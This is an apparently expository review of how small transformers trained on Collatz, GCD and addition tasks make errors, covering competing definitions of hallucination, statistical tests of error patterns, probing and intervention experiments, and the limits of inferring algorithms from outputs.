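Training on true statements protects a model from random hallucination only where a pattern links the questions to the answers and the model can learn it. The presence of such a pattern explains the difference between structured errors and hallucinations better than supervision does. For example, if a small transformer were trained on numbered people and their birthdays, with every date correct, it could only guess the birthday of a person who was not in the training data. It would be wrong 364 times out of 365 on average, and its wrong answers would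 be random hallucinations in the strictest sense, because they would be unrelated to the true dates.

Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that arise when a pattern exists but the model cannot use it. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it predicts from "out of" alone. The probability of "her mind" is therefore the same after both sentences, as is that of "his mind", so at least half of the model's answers will be wrong if the two sentences are equally common. The base-10 GCD model had the same problem when the last digits did not distinguish GCD 5 from GCD 15.

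DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a similar case. Language models receive words as tokens, here something like D, EEP, SEE and K, which obscure most of the individual letters much as base 10 obscures divisibility by 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, reliably counts the Ds correctly by spelling out the word first. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign that V3's error came mostly from the model rather than its training text.

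They accept part of the contrast that Charton and Narayanan draw. Real training text contains mistakes and popular misconceptions, and language models repeat some of them. A small transformer whose training answers come from a correct program cannot pick up errors this way.

### Facts in dispute and choices of words

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the definition of hallucination. Here is how three definitions apply to errors of different kinds:

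| Wrong answer | Irrelevant prediction (Charton and Narayanan) | Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Conflict with the given input (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 as the GCD of 30 and 45 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The wrong bit in a flip-flop sequence | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| 12,556,479,065 in the addition above | No | Yes | Yes |
| An invented birthday | Yes | Yes | No |

All three groups could agree on what a model did and still disagree on whether it hallucinated.

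Some definitions of hallucination do not mention truth. Kalai and Vempala (2024) introduced a mathematical framework in which a fact is any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on it, points out that a model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. For a Collatz model, leaving out truth makes no difference, since the program that generates the examples can produce every correct pair and no incorrect one. But if the program had a bug, a model that reproduced it would not be hallucinating in this sense. The framework is also strict, because a model hallucinates if it gives any positive probability to statements that cannot occur in the source. A transformer normally gives every token some probability, so even a Collatz model that never made a mistake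 under greedy decoding would count as hallucinating.

Other disagreements are about facts. A model trained on correct answers can still make errors unrelated to the truth, as the birthdays show. In long additions, more than half of each large model's errors fitted one of two recognisable types, so Charton and Narayanan's statement that large language models commonly hallucinate random solutions is too simple. How often errors are unrelated to the right answer depends on the task and the model, and the only way to find out is to examine the errors.

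The error rate also depends on the decoding method. Kalai and colleagues' bounds apply to the total probability that a model gives to wrong answers, which equals its error rate when it samples its answers. On pairs whose GCD shares no factor with 10, a base-10 model whose probabilities match the frequencies in this class would be wrong 28% of the time if it sampled. With greedy decoding, it would always output 1 and be wrong on only 16% of these pairs. Greedy decoding also turns scattered guesses into a single repeated error, so some of the regularity in the small models' mistakes comes from the decoding method.

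### No way to decline

Kalai and colleagues have a separate explanation for why language models still hallucinate after developers have trained them further to be accurate. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for declining to answer.

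They propose to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

Unlike a language model taking such a test, the small mathematical transformers have no way to decline to answer, and exact-match accuracy would give them no credit for declining. A GCD model must output a number for every pair, including pairs it cannot tell apart, so its wrong answers don't show whether it was confident or had no better option.

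If these models could decline to answer when their highest probability was below 0.9, and their probabilities matched the frequencies in each class, the base-10 GCD model would decline every question, including the 84% or so that it now gets right. It never gives an answer a probability above about 0.84, because some pairs in every class have a larger GCD than the one it answers. The base-27 Collatz model would do better. It would answer almost perfectly on the half of odd inputs whose last four bits settle the loop lengths, and decline the other half, where its best guess is right at most half the time. It would give almost no wrong answers, but its accuracy would fall by about 22 percentage points from 71%.

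## What an error pattern can and cannot prove

Charton and Narayanan describe their results as "a full account of the algorithms learned by the models", although they only compared inputs with outputs and did not examine the models' parameters or activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer). Inferring an algorithm from a pattern of errors requires two different kinds of evidence, first that the pattern is not a coincidence, and then that the network works in the way the pattern suggests.

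### How often chance would fit the ratios

Of the base-26 model's wrong predictions, 56% were within 0.1% of κ(n) times 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two. That figure means little until we know how many unrelated answers would come as close. Charton and Narayanan give no estimate, but we can work out a rough one in a few lines.

Suppose the wrong answers had nothing to do with κ(n), and their ratios to κ(n) were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a ratio between 2 and 4 was as likely as one between 4 and 8. The natural logarithms of successive powers of two are ln 2 = 0.693 apart. A tolerance of 0.1% on either side of each power covers 0.002 of that gap, so the chance of a hit is

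0.002 / ln 2 = 0.29%.

About 31 of the 10,675 errors would then qualify, instead of 6,004. The exact shape of the spread hardly matters, because the windows are so narrow that only peaks near powers of two could make many more errors qualify.

Counting errors that are off by a power of two can mislead, because 1 is also a power of two. Nearly half of the base-24 model's wrong answers are within 0.1% of the correct value, so their ratio to it is about 1, but they have nothing to do with missing halvings. Charton and Narayanan exclude them by counting only 2 and higher powers.

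Charton and Narayanan's full list of patterns covers more errors. A prediction may also lack several up-steps, each of which multiplies the ratio by 2/3, and its last one or two digits, which divides the ratio by 26 or 676. Allowing up to five missing up-steps and up to two missing digits gives 6 × 3 = 18 families of ratios. Together they would match about 5% of random answers (18 × 0.29%), still far below the observed share. But at a tolerance of 1%, the same families would match about 45% of random answers, even after allowing for overlaps. Charton and Narayanan give a tolerance of 0.1% for the near multiples but none for the other families.

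Chance does not plausibly explain the errors in odd bases, because most of them are exactly κ(n) times a power of two. Base 27 has about 270 billion eight-digit numbers, and for any given κ(n), at most five of them fit that pattern.

### Testing a rule

An answer that fits a rule is stronger evidence for that rule when the rule permits fewer answers. Suppose a model always answers with a number from 1 to 100, and is given pairs of integers with GCD 60. The rule "the answer is a common divisor" permits 12 answers (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 60), while the rule for the base-10 GCD model permits only the answer 20. A random guess would satisfy the first rule 12% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Three random guesses in a row would all satisfy the first rule about once in 580 attempts, and the second once in a million.

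These odds apply only to a rule chosen before anyone looks at the answers. Suppose a researcher has 20 wrong answers and tries 500 unrelated formulas on them, each of which fits a random answer 5% of the time. Each formula has a 0.26% chance of fitting five or more of the 20, but the chance that at least one of the 500 does is about 72%. That formula would appear to explain at least a quarter of the errors, but it would probably fit one or none of 20 new errors.

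Charton and Narayanan found their rule by plotting the ratios of the errors, and they don't mention holding out a second set of inputs to check it. This hardly matters for the common patterns, because the rule can be adjusted very little to fit the data. For a model like the one in base 27, k_max and all the limits on halvings follow from a single whole number, the number of bits learned, which has to account for about 28,600 errors.

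For the rare patterns, the tolerance for counting an error as a match matters. In base 26, 13 of the 1,473 hard errors fit the formula with k = 8 and k' = 1. If the wrong answers were spread over a factor of 26, about one would fall within 0.1% of the formula's value by chance, and about nine within 1%. Without a stated tolerance, the 13 cases are not good evidence that the model ever applied eight up-steps.

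New inputs show whether a rule holds for the rest of one model's answers, but only a comparison with other models can show whether the rule comes from the task or from that particular model. Charton and Narayanan gave the same 100,000 inputs to their base-15 and base-17 models. Both models were right on 80,997 inputs and both were wrong on 16,955, leaving only 2,048 on which one was right and the other wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3,200.

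Failing on the same inputs is weaker evidence than giving the same wrong answers, since the inputs may simply be hard. The base-24 and base-32 models fail on the same inputs but give different wrong answers. In bases 15 and 17, the power-of-two rule accounts for about three quarters of the wrong answers themselves, which is much stronger evidence.

An error pattern also supports a rule only for the kinds of input tested. Gomezjurado trained one model on single Collatz steps, leaving out all odd numbers for which calculating 3n + 1 takes more than two steps of carrying. The model was right on 99.9% of even inputs but only 38.3% of odd ones. If the test set had left out the same numbers, the model might have appeared to have mastered 3n + 1.

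### Same outputs, different computations

If a rule passes all these tests, we know which answer the model gives to each input, but not how it computes that answer. In the earlier example with n = 149, the rule for base 27 gives the answer 28. The model could get there by going up to 224 and then halving three times, through 112 and 56, or by calculating (3n + 1)/16 = 448/16 = 28 directly. A network that used the second method would not carry out three separate halvings, so "too few halvings" would describe its answers but not its computation.

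Charton and Narayanan give two algorithms for κ(n). The first counts the ones at the end of n and then repeats the up-step that many times. The second checks after each step whether the number is still odd. Both always return the same result, and the models may well use neither. The base-24 model gets most inputs with eight up-steps right although it has only five layers, so it probably doesn't carry out the steps one after another.

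Modular addition provides the best-known case of two procedures with the same outputs. The sum wraps around, as hours do on a clock face, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. The networks usually placed the numbers around a circle, and Zhong and colleagues described two ways of adding them from there:

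- The Clock procedure adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so the sum is at 390°, which is the same as 30°, or one o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, so to add two angles it has to multiply these values with one another.
- The Pizza procedure averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is at an angle of 15°, inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 are on the same line through the centre, at 15° or 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30°. No multiplication is necessary.

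Each procedure gives every candidate answer c a score, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest one. For numbers a and b, with p numbers on the circle and w = 2πf/p for some whole number f, the scores are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It doesn't depend on c, so it can't change which candidate scores highest unless it is zero, which happens when a and b are opposite each other, like 10 and 4 on a clock face. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor can be as small as 0.027, and a little noise could then change the result. The networks avoid this problem by using several circles with different values of f, so that two numbers that are almost opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

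Zhong and colleagues attributed the Clock procedure to a network with ordinary attention, and the Pizza procedure to one whose attention they had fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both networks reached 100% accuracy, so there were no errors to compare. Instead, they measured how much the score each network gave the correct answer depended on the difference a − b. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the score depends mainly on this difference, the value was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention.

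The researchers also deliberately damaged the networks by keeping one circle and deleting the rest of the information about the inputs. The accuracy of the supposed Pizza network fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain differences a − b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. These errors distinguished two networks that had been indistinguishable by their answers before the damage.

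Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the same two networks and examined all the neurons belonging to one circle as a group. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs was along two directions, and the points filled a disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle produces. The researchers conclude that both networks use the same algorithm, and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both types as using a single method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, with low-level differences.

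The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, so part of the disagreement is about how different two computations can be and still count as one algorithm. The mathematics is undisputed. Both formulas select the same answer for every pair, except where the factor is zero, so we could not tell which formula a network uses from a complete table of its answers. If researchers with full access to the same two networks can disagree about their algorithm, a list of outputs is unlikely to settle the question.

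### When no number of tests is enough

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to read a sequence of bits and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find which units carried the running result, they replaced the values of some units with values from a second sequence and checked whether the network carried on as if it had read that sequence. The smallest set of units for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This difference in size does not depend on how one names algorithms.

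They also prove a general limit. Consider a claim about how a network computes, and the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. Let D be the average amount of information per trial that distinguishes the two in the best possible experiment of the permitted kind. To establish the claim with a probability of error of at most α then takes at least

ln(1/α) / D

trials on average. If the experimenter can only choose inputs and read outputs, and both mechanisms always give the same outputs, D is zero and no number of trials is enough.

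He and colleagues built such a case from two noisy networks, one with feedback between its units and one without. At the moment of measurement, both networks had the same output probabilities for every input, so comparing those outputs could never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit distinguished them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four.

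Error patterns still rule out many explanations. The base-27 Collatz model, for example, must somehow distinguish inputs ending in 0101 from those ending in 1101. When a model treats two groups alike in its answers, that is much weaker evidence that it can't distinguish them, because it may represent the difference without using it. Either could be true of the odd-base models that always predicted loop lengths of (1, 1), and finding out which requires looking at their activations.

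### What a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property of the input from a network's activations. Gomezjurado applied probes to a model with six encoder and six decoder layers that learned single Collatz steps in base 8 on integers up to 10,000. After 2,000 training steps, a probe classified inputs as odd or even from the encoder's vectors with 99.7% accuracy, while the model gave the correct output for only about 38% of inputs. The model's accuracy did not jump until around step 44,000. Gomezjurado concludes that the encoder learns the structure of the task early and that the decoder takes much longer to use it.

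The 99.7% is less remarkable than it looks, because in base 8 the last digit alone determines a number's last three bits, including its parity. Even an untrained encoder passes on information about its input tokens, so the natural comparison is with a probe on one, which Gomezjurado does not report. The probe for the fourth bit, which depends on the second-last digit, started at 68% and peaked at about 96% only around step 130,000, so the encoder was still changing long after parity had become readable. A parity probe in base 27, where parity depends on every digit, would be a better test of whether an encoder has learned any arithmetic.

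Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a layer contains the information, which later layers may not use. The probe also has its own trained parameters, and the input completely determines the correct answer, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the answer itself from any layer that preserves the input. Showing that a network uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the output.

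### Swapping and resetting parts of a model

Gomezjurado made four changes of this kind. Each of them counts against a particular explanation of the late jump in accuracy:

| Change | Result in the main run | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a trained encoder fixed and train a new decoder | 70% accuracy at step 24,000, compared with 66,000 when both parts start from scratch | The state of the encoder makes no difference |
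| Keep a trained decoder fixed and train a new encoder | Accuracy declines | A trained decoder is all the model needs |
| Keep a trained encoder fixed and reset the decoder to step 2,000 | 91.9% at step 22,000 and 97.6% in the end, compared with 86.1% from scratch | The decoder learns slowly whatever it receives |
| Remove the parity direction from the encoder's vectors | Accuracy falls by up to 8.2 percentage points | The decoder ignores this direction |

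The first three results don't establish that the decoder is the bottleneck, though Gomezjurado takes them as evidence that it is. The trained encoders came from a fully trained model, not from step 2,000, when the probe first succeeded. If the encoder needed tens of thousands of steps to develop useful vectors, starting with a finished one would also shorten the delay. Gomezjurado even writes that if the encoder were the bottleneck, the transplant should shorten the delay substantially, which it did. A more decisive experiment would be to freeze the encoder at step 2,000 and train only the decoder. If the decoder learned as fast as it does with the finished encoder, the early encoder would already have contained everything the decoder needed.

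The failure of the transplanted decoder is also ambiguous. A decoder learns to decode the vectors of the encoder it trained with. A new encoder would have to represent its inputs in the same way, which may be difficult even if decoding itself is easy.

The advantage in final accuracy did not survive a change of training data. Gomezjurado repeated three of the conditions with two other random samples:

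| Training | Main run | Second sample | Third sample | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts from scratch | 86.1% | 94.4% | 96.4% | 92.3% |
| Fixed encoder, decoder reset to step 2,000 | 97.6% | 62.0% | 95.9% | 85.2% |
| Fixed encoder, new decoder | 92.4% | 54.4% | 93.6% | 80.1% |

On average, training both parts from scratch gave the best result. The faster start is a more robust finding, since the model with the reset decoder improved without a visible plateau in two of the three runs. But the comparison between 97.6% and 86.1% in the paper's abstract depends on which run is chosen.

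The removal of the parity direction is the only one of the four changes that tests whether the decoder uses what a probe has found. The probe defines a direction u in the space of the encoder's vectors, with length 1, and Gomezjurado replaces each vector h with

h − (h · u) u,

which has no component along u. The resulting loss of accuracy peaked at step 18,000, shortly before the model's accuracy jumped. So at that point the decoder probably did rely on this direction to some extent. Removing a random direction for comparison, which Gomezjurado does not report, would show how much of the damage comes from disturbing the vectors at all.

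By step 22,000 the loss had shrunk to 0.3 points. The decoder still needed parity, because odd and even numbers require different calculations, so the information must have reached it another way, perhaps along other directions or through the last digit's vector. If trying to remove a feature has little effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

### How far the single step resembles the long one

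These experiments provide little direct evidence about the models of Charton and Narayanan. A single Collatz step has no loops, so it has no equivalent of counting up-steps or halvings. The numbers are smaller by a factor of 100 million, and the decoder has six layers instead of one.

Results in base 2 depend heavily on the set-up. Gomezjurado's base-2 model reached 56% accuracy at training step 16,000, then collapsed to zero and never recovered. At the collapse, the estimated number of dimensions occupied by the encoder's vectors fell from 5.2 to 1.0, so the vectors had become almost useless for telling inputs apart. The base alone cannot be the cause, since Charton and Narayanan's base-2 models got about 98% of the much harder long steps right. Gomezjurado reports that the model had memorised its 1,000 training examples, and suggests that regularisation, which pushes the parameters towards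 small values during training, later destroyed this memorised solution.

What the encoder learns also seems to be tied to its task. When Gomezjurado combined a trained Collatz encoder with a new decoder for GCDs, the model reached 63.2%, compared with 72.6% for one trained on GCDs from scratch. About 61% of random pairs have GCD 1, so a model that always answers 1 would do almost as well as the combined model. In the other direction, a GCD encoder with a new Collatz decoder reached 9.5%. The Collatz task takes one number as input and the GCD task takes two, which may be enough to explain the failure.

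### Correct digits behind wrong answers

Probes can also test whether a network that gives a wrong answer has any information about the right one. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) investigates this in Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion parameters. The model made 3,329 mistakes in 319,972 additions of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, so the probing focused on that digit.

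Sun and colleagues selected 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct digit. In the last layers, the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time.

Because about half of the model's answers are right, a probe that only read the model's own answer would identify the correct digit about half the time. A probe with 90% overall accuracy must have identified the correct digit for at least 80% of the sums that the model got wrong.

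Sun and colleagues checked whether the probes had learned to add. They trained probes at an early layer to read the digits of the two operands, and these were 88% to 100% accurate, depending on the digit. But probes for the correct sum did poorly at early layers, where they should have succeeded if they were doing the addition themselves. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because later layers might present the operands in a form that makes addition easier for a probe.

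Sun and colleagues suggest that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the sum, and that the probes extract it better than the model's own output layer does. They think this is more plausible than the model holding a clean copy of the correct answer and failing to write it.

A test by Sun and colleagues supports this caution. They used a probe to flag suspicious steps in solutions to word problems, then asked the model to redo those steps. The model corrected at most 21 of the 178 wrong steps that the probe flagged. Because they changed the prompt and not the activations, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the representation that the probe reads.

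This differs from the sense of knowing more than one can tell in Charton and Narayanan's title. With their odd-base models, one can usually recover the correct value from the wrong answer, up to a power of two. Gemma's answer contains none of the additional information.

The method of Sun and colleagues would be a good test of the explanation for the GCD errors. The evidence that the base-10 model cannot distinguish GCD 5 from GCD 15 is that it gives the same answer for both. If a probe could separate the two groups using the model's activations, but a probe on an untrained model could not, the trained model would have learned something about divisibility by 3 that does not show in its answers.

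### Testing a mechanism for the Collatz errors

Even access to a network's activations doesn't guarantee a single correct explanation of its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several explanations passed the usual tests. Different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and different algorithms could each match the effects of interventions.

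Narrow claims are easier to establish than complete algorithms. Before running their tests, He and colleagues wrote down claims about seven language models and the number of interventions they expected to need. Most of the claims concerned how few parts of a model are enough to carry a particular piece of information. They established 220 of the 223 claims, 89% of them with a number of interventions within the predicted range.

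One could test Charton and Narayanan's idea of a general formula for κ(n) in the same way. If a model inserts the loop lengths into such a formula, some part of the network should carry them separately from the number itself, and an experimenter could replace them. For example, 149 rises to 224 in one up-step, and the base-27 model should answer 28, which is 224 halved three times. The number 141 rises to 212 in one up-step and needs two halvings. The experimenter would run the model on 149 but copy the activations of the suspected part from a run on 141. If that part carries only the loop lengths, the model should halve 224 twice and answer 56.

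If no such replacement works for any part of the network, the model may have a separate formula for each group of inputs, or it may mix the loop lengths with the digits too thoroughly for the lengths to be moved separately. A real test would need larger numbers, because the models almost never saw numbers this small in training. It would also need many pairs, with the expected answers fixed in advance.
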